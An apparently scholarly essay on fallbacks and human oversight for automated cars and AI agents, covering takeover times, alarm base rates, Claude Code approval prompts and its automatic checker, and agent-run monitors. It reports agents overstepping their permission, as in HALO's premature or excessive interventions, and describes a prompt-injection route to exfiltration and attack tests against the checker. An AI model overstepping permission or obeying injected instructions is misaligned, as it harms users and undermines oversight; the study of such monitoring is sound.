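The Cruise car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. A *safe state* is more demanding because the system must be able to remain in it without causing harm. The definition includes how long the system can remain there and what that depends on. For example, a reactor that has shut down is in a safe state only while its cooling works.

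An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. Its fallback has to keep it flying, but fuel is limited, so planners must ensure that a runway is always within reach. This is why twin-engine airliners crossing an ocean must stay within a set flying time, often three hours, of an airport they could reach on one engine. A cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center, one of the examples in Nagarajan and colleagues, has a harsher fallback. If it leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated one. This may well destroy the drone, but it should come down where there are no people.

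A car that stops in a tunnel may be hit by other vehicles, and there may be no hard shoulder. If the car's main computer fails 600 metres from the exit, driving out at 50 kilometres an hour takes 43 seconds. A simple lane-keeping program that can drive for those 43 seconds is often a better fallback than stopping, provided that the brakes and at least some of the sensors still work. Under the coverage rule, a car without such a program shouldn't enter the tunnel. A filter that checks only the next few seconds would not keep the car out, because driving into the tunnel is safe at the time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a similar gap by checking whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the trip feasible.

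Suppose a software agent is converting a shop's customer database to a new format, and a monitor stops the agent halfway through. Neither the old version of the website nor the new one can read all the records. Pausing for approval may be worse than stopping, because if the agent has locked the customer table, nobody can place an order until a person responds. If the agent started the conversion as a separate job, stopping the agent might not stop the conversion.

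An agent converting an online shop's database to a new format should be able to stop partway without breaking the shop. For a small database, the whole conversion can be a single transaction, which the database software cancels automatically if anything interrupts it. For a large one, engineers can create safe states along the way. They add the new format beside the old one, have the website write to both, copy the existing records across, switch the website over, and only then delete the old format. The agent can stop between any two stages, or partway through the copying, and the shop keeps working. The best time to ask for approval is just before the final deletion, because it is the only stage that is hard to reverse.

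### Stopping, undoing or restarting an agent

When a monitor predicts that an agent's run will fail, stopping the run saves money but leaves the task unfinished. Undoing the agent's actions restores an earlier state, but only for things the system has a copy of. An engineer can restore files from a snapshot but can't take back a sent email, and a customer who gets a refund will still remember the charge. Undoing a single action may also leave the agent with the same mistaken plan. Restarting gives the agent a fresh attempt, but it uses more computation and discards any good work from the abandoned run.

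*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping a run with two ways of restarting it. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. The monitor, FailFast, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, a small fraction of the agents' size. It reads the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and its latest edit. The researchers trained it to predict whether the run would succeed and how many of the required tests the current code would pass. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps because early signals are noisy. The user chooses what share of successful runs it may wrongly stop, and this sets the alarm threshold.

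With this false-alarm budget set at 5%, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failing runs of one agent, Qwen3.6-27B, and saved 20.4% of the tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. The monitor also stops about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, or roughly 3 in every 100 runs overall, but the cost per completed task still falls by about 16%. Without retraining, the same monitor saved 16.0% of the tokens with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose internal probabilities are hidden from outsiders.

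The researchers allowed more false alarms for restarts because a second attempt can repair them. A *cold restart* discards everything. RestartSmart also restarts the same model without the earlier conversation, but gives it the abandoned run's edits as unverified work that it can inspect, apply or ignore. Wang and colleagues left out written summaries of the first attempt because these tended to make the agent stick to its earlier mistakes.

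With a 25% false-alarm budget, RestartSmart raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while cold restarts raised it only to 66.8%.

| Per 100 tasks | Cold restart | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Of these, completed on the second attempt | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Of these, failed on the second attempt | 4.4 | 1.4 |
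| Net change in tasks completed | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Cold restarts recovered about as many tasks as they lost. They also provide a control for chance, which the studies of mid-run interventions often lacked. The saved edits gave a 5-point advantage. About 3 points of it came from repairing the damage from the monitor's false alarms, and only 2 from rescuing runs that were really failing. A designer who can't make a trigger more accurate may therefore gain as much by making its mistakes less harmful.

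The timing of the stop also matters. After an alarm, RestartSmart lets the agent reach its next edit, then stops the run once five steps have passed without another edit. When the researchers stopped runs immediately, the second attempt failed on 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, compared with 8.8% when they waited, because it started from half-finished changes. This is the database problem on a smaller scale, with settled code as the safe state.

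Two other agents gained 3 to 4 points. For comparison, the researchers also tested having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, advise the agent during its run. This raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points. The critic in the tests by Vasudev and colleagues similarly disrupted capable agents.

The gains come from 100 test tasks with five runs each, and Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. RestartSmart also used more computation than the cold restarts, so its lead might shrink with equal budgets. Above all, every run took place in a disposable copy of the code, where a failed attempt harms nothing outside it. An agent that restarts in the middle of a live database conversion has no fresh copy to go back to. Without the earlier conversation, it could convert the same records twice unless the first agent had kept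 a list of those it had finished.

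## Handing control or approval to a person

When MCAS pushed the nose of a 737 MAX down on a false reading, Boeing relied on the pilot to respond correctly within three seconds. Many other designs fall back on a person. A driver takes the wheel when an automated car reaches its limits, a programmer approves an agent's commands, and remote staff give advice when a robotaxi's software has low confidence about how to proceed at a junction. The theory of deferral accounts for the helper's mistakes, but it takes the error rate as given. That rate depends heavily on the design, including how much practice and warning people get, how many false alarms they see, and how many requests they receive at once.

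### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why a person can be a poor fallback. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. The irony is that automation removes much of what a person needs to do either job well.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, at a time when the process is behaving abnormally and takes more skill than usual to control.

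Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond to an alarm within seconds has no time to do this.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens, even highly motivated people no longer notice changes reliably. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had this kind of job, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip.

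Even an alert expert may be unable to check a computer's decisions. If engineers gave it those decisions because it can weigh more information than a person, and do so faster, then no person can verify each one as it happens, and the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

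The paper makes an argument and cites a few supporting studies, but later research has tested parts of that argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the tool, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

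*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The cars steered and controlled their own speed, but the driver had to keep supervising. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road more and did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone. Their mental workload did not change significantly, so the automation doesn't seem to have freed much effort for watching for hazards.

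### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars go further and let the driver stop watching, provided the driver takes over when asked. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines *takeover time* as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

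Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature. The same average appears in other work and seems to come from SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. A car on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in that time. But the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and in 19.79 seconds the car would travel about 600 metres.

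Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average is too short for many drivers. If the average is 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.2, and the times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 4% of drivers would need more than seven seconds, the budget researchers most often test.

A driver who has started steering may not yet understand the traffic. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in various studies with the takeover times in those studies. The recommended budgets left an average of six seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the takeover time. Very short budgets produce fast takeovers, but drivers tend to overreact, so a fast takeover is not necessarily safe.

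A longer warning helps only up to a point. If the request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. One study in the review found that seven seconds was too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. That is sensible, but the size of the buffer is still largely guesswork, partly because researchers don't agree on what a good takeover is. Some count a takeover as successful if it leaves a large margin before a collision, but drivers often get that margin by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may reduce their trust in the automation.

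The request to take over can also come too late. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that warnings came an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. A driver who relied on those warnings would almost always react too late. The car needs its own fallback, such as slowing down in its lane, for drivers who don't respond in time.

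### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A person who reviews alarms faces a different problem, because a fairly accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose one of an agent's actions in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
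| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every one, only 9% of alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. A safer agent lowers the share of real alarms because it takes fewer dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, fewer than 1% of alarms are real.

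People tend to respond to fewer alarms when more of them are false. In an experiment that Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, participants worked on a task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that was real. If reviewers did the same with the monitor above, they would respond to 8% of its alarms, and the share of dangerous actions they stopped would fall from 90% to about 7%. This is only an illustration, because 8% is far below the rates Bliss and colleagues tested.

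Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are real, is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as checking an alarm, an alarm with an 8% chance of being real is worth checking every time. If missing a danger is only 5 times as bad, none of these alarms is worth checking. It can therefore be reasonable to ignore most alarms, but not to choose at random which ones to ignore.

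Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders in a medical records system and found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. These figures don't show whether the clinicians were ignoring useful advice or correctly dismissing useless advice. An experimenter can tell these apart by planting a known danger, as Anthropic did with approval prompts.

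### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Before Anthropic introduced auto mode, its checking program, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

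The study Anthropic published in August is much stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the checking program's decisions on the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

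| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Program allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the program stopped 89%. Having a person review every command after the program would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the program alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the program stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. Their errors therefore overlapped with the program's, which limited the benefit of adding a reviewer, just as a shared fault limits the benefit of adding sensors.

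Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed the same. That fits Bainbridge's argument about attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. We can't attribute the whole drop to fatigue unless the researchers set the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

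Anthropic paid for the study and sells the program. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people guarding their own files would presumably be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, both of which should have helped. A more realistic setting might narrow the gap, but closing it would take an enormous change in behaviour.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This result agrees with the study's and comes from real projects, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions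 from people who had agreed to share their data.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let the agent run, without asking, any shell command or any script in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would probably have run with no check at all.

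Users pay more attention to other kinds of decision. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People also reject plans because they want something different, so they aren't necessarily thirteen times better at spotting danger in them. But users know what they want, and a plan lets them use that knowledge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise found that much of their oversight happens before the agent starts work, when they revise its plan or suggest a solution.

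Approving a plan doesn't make each later command safe. A person might approve a plan to "remove the old test folders", but the agent could then add `~/` to the delete command, which would also target the user's home directory.

### What the automatic check misses

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The program still has substantial gaps. It missed 11% of the commands in the study and 17% of the agent's real oversteps in the earlier test.

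Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past the program. After Anthropic strengthened the program in response, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary mistakes, so these percentages don't predict the program's error rate in daily use.

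Willison accepts that the program is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but worries about what it still lets through, mainly *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup work, but if the tool is malicious, it can steal every file the agent can access. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to run agents where they can't access anything they could seriously damage or leak.

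Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. But with auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the check had almost nothing left to prevent. The results are encouraging about the models but provide almost no evidence of the check's value. The test also covered only 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times, and an attacker would need only one success with a scenario it left out.

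Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This could work when someone has time to think about one important change, but the study gives little reason to expect it to work when the change comes after fifty other prompts in the same afternoon.

### How many people it takes

In the cases so far, a person has been available to answer each request. The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If 1,000 robotaxis each need one minute of help every two hours, they make about 8.3 requests a minute and keep about 8 helpers busy. If the rate rises to ten requests an hour per car, about 167 helpers are busy.

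Suppose the company has 12 helpers on duty. In ordinary conditions, with requests arriving at random, a car waits about three seconds for help on average. At ten requests an hour per car, each car would drive for five minutes and then need a minute of help. But 12 helpers can finish only 12 requests a minute, so at any time about 60 cars are driving, 12 are getting help, and the other 928 are waiting. The average wait is 77 minutes.

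The staffing level looked generous on the assumption that cars would need help at different times. But a power cut, a snowstorm or a software fault affects many cars at once. Designers who rely on a person as the fallback therefore have to plan for peak demand, or give the system something acceptable to do when nobody answers.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But they also sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a surge in these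 requests, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in many cities. They answer the cars' questions but don't watch or drive the cars, and a car can reject their advice. A signal between a car and a helper takes about a quarter of a second or less, even if the helper is in the Philippines, so distance was not the bottleneck. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If each check took one minute and no other city needed help, 70 helpers could answer about five requests an hour from each of 800 cars. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made or how long each check took.

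In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the peak of the outage. It had about 800 cars in the area, so many must have stopped more than once, though some reports described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

The delays also affected emergency responders. The city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport agency, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

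Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is fair, since each car seems to have done what its designers intended, but the rule for when a car should ask for confirmation was also part of the design. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and had not adjusted them for hundreds of cars facing dark junctions at the same time.

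Under the deferral rule, the drawbacks of consulting a helper include the wait, which depends on everyone else's requests. A second opinion is worth a ten-second pause at a dark junction, but not a ten-minute pause in the path of an ambulance. In the second case, the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop or, if its confidence is too low, pull over somewhere it won't block traffic. A car with access to the queue length could make that choice before it reaches the junction.

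Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they ask helpers less often. This is the right remedy if the helpers nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but it makes the cars somewhat less safe if the helpers sometimes prevented a mistake. Waymo hasn't published figures that would show how often they did. The company also told city officials that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that it would not say how many people it had added. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That month, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules for robotaxis during major events, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks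 tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Support the reviewer or replace the review?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skill and attention that supervision requires. Users must judge a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations while pursuing their own goals. Many take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the reviewer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

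Their proposals include:

- asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together
- scheduling breaks, rotating staff and having people regularly do the work without AI
- making sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it
- planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

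Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation and decision-making, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Some also have drawbacks. For example, measuring how long employees spend on each review is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employees can learn to leave a window open longer without reading it.

Planting errors would let a company estimate review quality instead of guessing, though only roughly. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%, so the company would need to pool results across reviewers or plant many errors. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That risk seems smaller if the company tells reviewers about the practice and reveals each planted error right after the decision.

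The argument for automatic checking is that most of these measures depend on people becoming good at something they do badly. A checking program doesn't get tired. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured in its earlier test, the program would flag about 480 of every 100,000 actions, and about 17% of those would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would see far fewer prompts, and a much larger share of them would deserve attention.

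Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include automatic checks for properties that don't require judgment, but they object to relying on better tools alone. Bainbridge's argument applies again, because the program handles the easy decisions and leaves the hard ones to the user. When repeated blocks send Claude Code back to manual approval, the user may have been doing something else for hours, so a bare "allow this command?" is a poor handover. They need to know what the agent was trying to do, why the program blocked it, and what will happen if they refuse.

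People and programs also know different things. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were misjudgments about whether the user had consented. Users are poor at spotting a dangerous command among fifty harmless ones, but they know whether they meant to delete the branches on the shared server. So it makes sense to have the program look for danger and ask the person about intent. The study in which testers missed so many commands didn't try this arrangement, so its benefit is still unmeasured.

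### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run power and water supplies. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside that class, and cars come under separate vehicle legislation.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. For some uses of remote biometric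 identification, such as matching faces from cameras, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. All 1,053 Claude Code testers had the power to stop the command, but 910 let it through. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator grounds to ask for more than a stop button, but the article sets no minimum catch rate, response time or staffing level.

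Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

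## Asking questions and offering help unprompted

Fixed settings or a separate monitor trigger most approval prompts and alarms, but an agent can also decide for itself to contact a person. It may ask for information or permission, or offer help that nobody requested.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent filing someone's expenses when the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. If the agent asks the user what the limit is, the answer affects which action is best. If it asks whether it may open the expense policy on the company's shared drive, it has already chosen an action and only needs permission. Suppose the agent also finds a taxi receipt in the user's inbox and suggests claiming for that too. The user then has to decide whether they want the extra help.

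An agent can often look up a fact instead of asking about it, but it can look up permission only if someone has already written it down. An unrequested offer of help interrupts a person who may be busy.

### Horvitz's thresholds

The standard analysis of unrequested help, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and draft an appointment.

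Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, and let each outcome have a value between 0 and 1. The values below are only examples.

| Option | If the user wants the help | If the user doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

Each expected value is *p* times the first number plus (1 − *p*) times the second. The best option changes where two expected values are equal:

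- silence and asking: 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, so *p* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43
- asking and acting: 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, so *p* = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78

The program should therefore stay silent when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. In general, the threshold for moving from a cautious option to a bolder one is *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is how much worse the bolder option is if the user doesn't want the help and *G* is how much better it is if they do.

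If the program couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 0.625. At that probability, silence and acting are each worth 0.625 and asking is worth about 0.76. Asking has its largest advantage at this point, so if a question became about 0.14 worse for the user, asking would never be the best option. That could easily happen when the user is concentrating on something difficult.

Circumstances can raise or lower the thresholds. For someone in a hurry, silence when they want help might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, so the program should start asking at 0.30. Horvitz also points out that an unwanted calendar window is less annoying on a larger screen, because it covers less of the user's work. That lowers the threshold for acting.

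LookOut learned to estimate *p* from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could change the values or set the thresholds directly. If the program couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, which was still useful and less likely to be wrong. It also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because data from several users showed that they needed more time to read them. The paper explains the design but doesn't test whether people got more done with LookOut.

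One weakness of the method is that *p* covers only whether the user wants the help. LookOut could be certain that someone wanted a meeting and still choose the wrong date. An AI agent also takes many kinds of action, so a single set of values won't fit them all. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the expected benefit of an answer with the effort of giving it, separately for each decision.

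Suppose an agent is 90% sure what the user means. A wrong guess loses 1 point in a word game and 100 in a medical diagnosis, and answering a question takes user effort equivalent to 0.5 points. A correct answer removes the 10% risk of a wrong guess, which is worth 0.1 points in the game and 10 in the diagnosis, so the agent should ask only in the diagnosis. If it asked only when its confidence was below 80%, it would ask in neither case. Dong and colleagues' method doesn't need a threshold tuned for each task, but a person or system still has to estimate the stakes and the user's effort.

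### Asking often enough to reach a set success rate

Values like these are hard to choose. A designer may find it easier to say that a robot should complete 90% of its tasks and ask for as much help as that takes. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can set the threshold for asking from such a target. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, first applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

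1. The model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option that scores above a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

To find the cutoff, the designer collects scenarios in which the right option is known and ranks them by the model's confidence in that option, from highest to lowest. With 99 scenarios and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th confidence. Suppose it is 0.2, and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.3, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option is above the cutoff, so the robot goes ahead.

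If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, where the right option passes the cutoff. The robot then either carries out that option or offers it to a person, who picks it. This proof does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. If the scores are poor, the cutoff falls and the robot asks more often.

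For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues rank each calibration task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. It completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. However, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of the tasks.

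The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- New scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios.
- The person always answers correctly.
- The robot has an accurate description of its surroundings and can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

In an office kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, just above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The second assumption is just as doubtful, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved many dangerous commands. If a robot asks for help in 60% of tasks and the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the success rate can fall by up to 6 points.

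The success rate is also an average. A robot that succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones meets an 85% target if a fifth of its tasks are hard. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot's questions are sensible either, because a robot that asks about everything would also meet the target.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods ask the right questions. They wrote a clear and an ambiguous version of each of 1,000 kitchen tasks. A robot should ask which of two mugs the user prefers, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly at telling when to ask. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers are a poor measure of its uncertainty. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

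Later work relaxes some of KnowNo's assumptions or replaces the person who provides help. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains the agent's policy and its threshold together to reach a set reliability at the lowest cost. *Conf-Gen* (2026) has a web agent try again instead of asking for help. Single attempts succeeded nearly 60% of the time. With fewer than two attempts on average, the method guaranteed at least one success in more than 65% of tasks, and with more attempts, in nearly 80%. A language model judged success, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. Repeated attempts are also unsuitable for booking a hotel unless the agent can rehearse in a simulation.

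*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with robots that may be unable to carry out a plan. The robot samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A second model scores the descriptions against the user's instruction, along with the option "none of the above". In the paper's example, someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The model gives one hole a score of 0.42 and another 0.39, so the robot asks whether the person means left or right. If only "none of the above" passes the cutoff, a question won't help, so the robot asks a person to take over the movement. The person's corrections become training data.

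### Offers that come too early or go too far

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, unlike KnowNo's robot, were given no instruction. It simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps for 50 fictional people, along with files and databases, and created 400 scenarios in which ordinary events unfold and nobody asks for help. For example, a calendar entry for a trip might mean that the person will need supplies they don't have. The agent could look things up and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something such as a draft, or take an action such as sending a message. Twenty experts judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and accepted doing nothing when it was the right choice.

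Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. GPT-OSS-20B did worst, with 30.4%. In 61% of the rejected responses, the model helped too early or did more than the situation or the user's permission allowed. Only about 6% were cases where the model stayed silent when the user needed help.

The scenarios deliberately include moments when it is too early to help, so these shares don't show how often agents would overstep in ordinary use. Only one expert judged each response, and people can disagree widely about timing, as the three annotators of the 56-action run did. The main pattern is still fairly convincing, because early or excessive help made up more than half of the rejections for all four types of need and in all ten areas of life tested, from health to travel.

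Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of related models at the same points in the same scenarios.

| Change of model | Shared points | Change in how often the agent intervened | Change in acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B | 201 | +27.4 points | +14.4 points |
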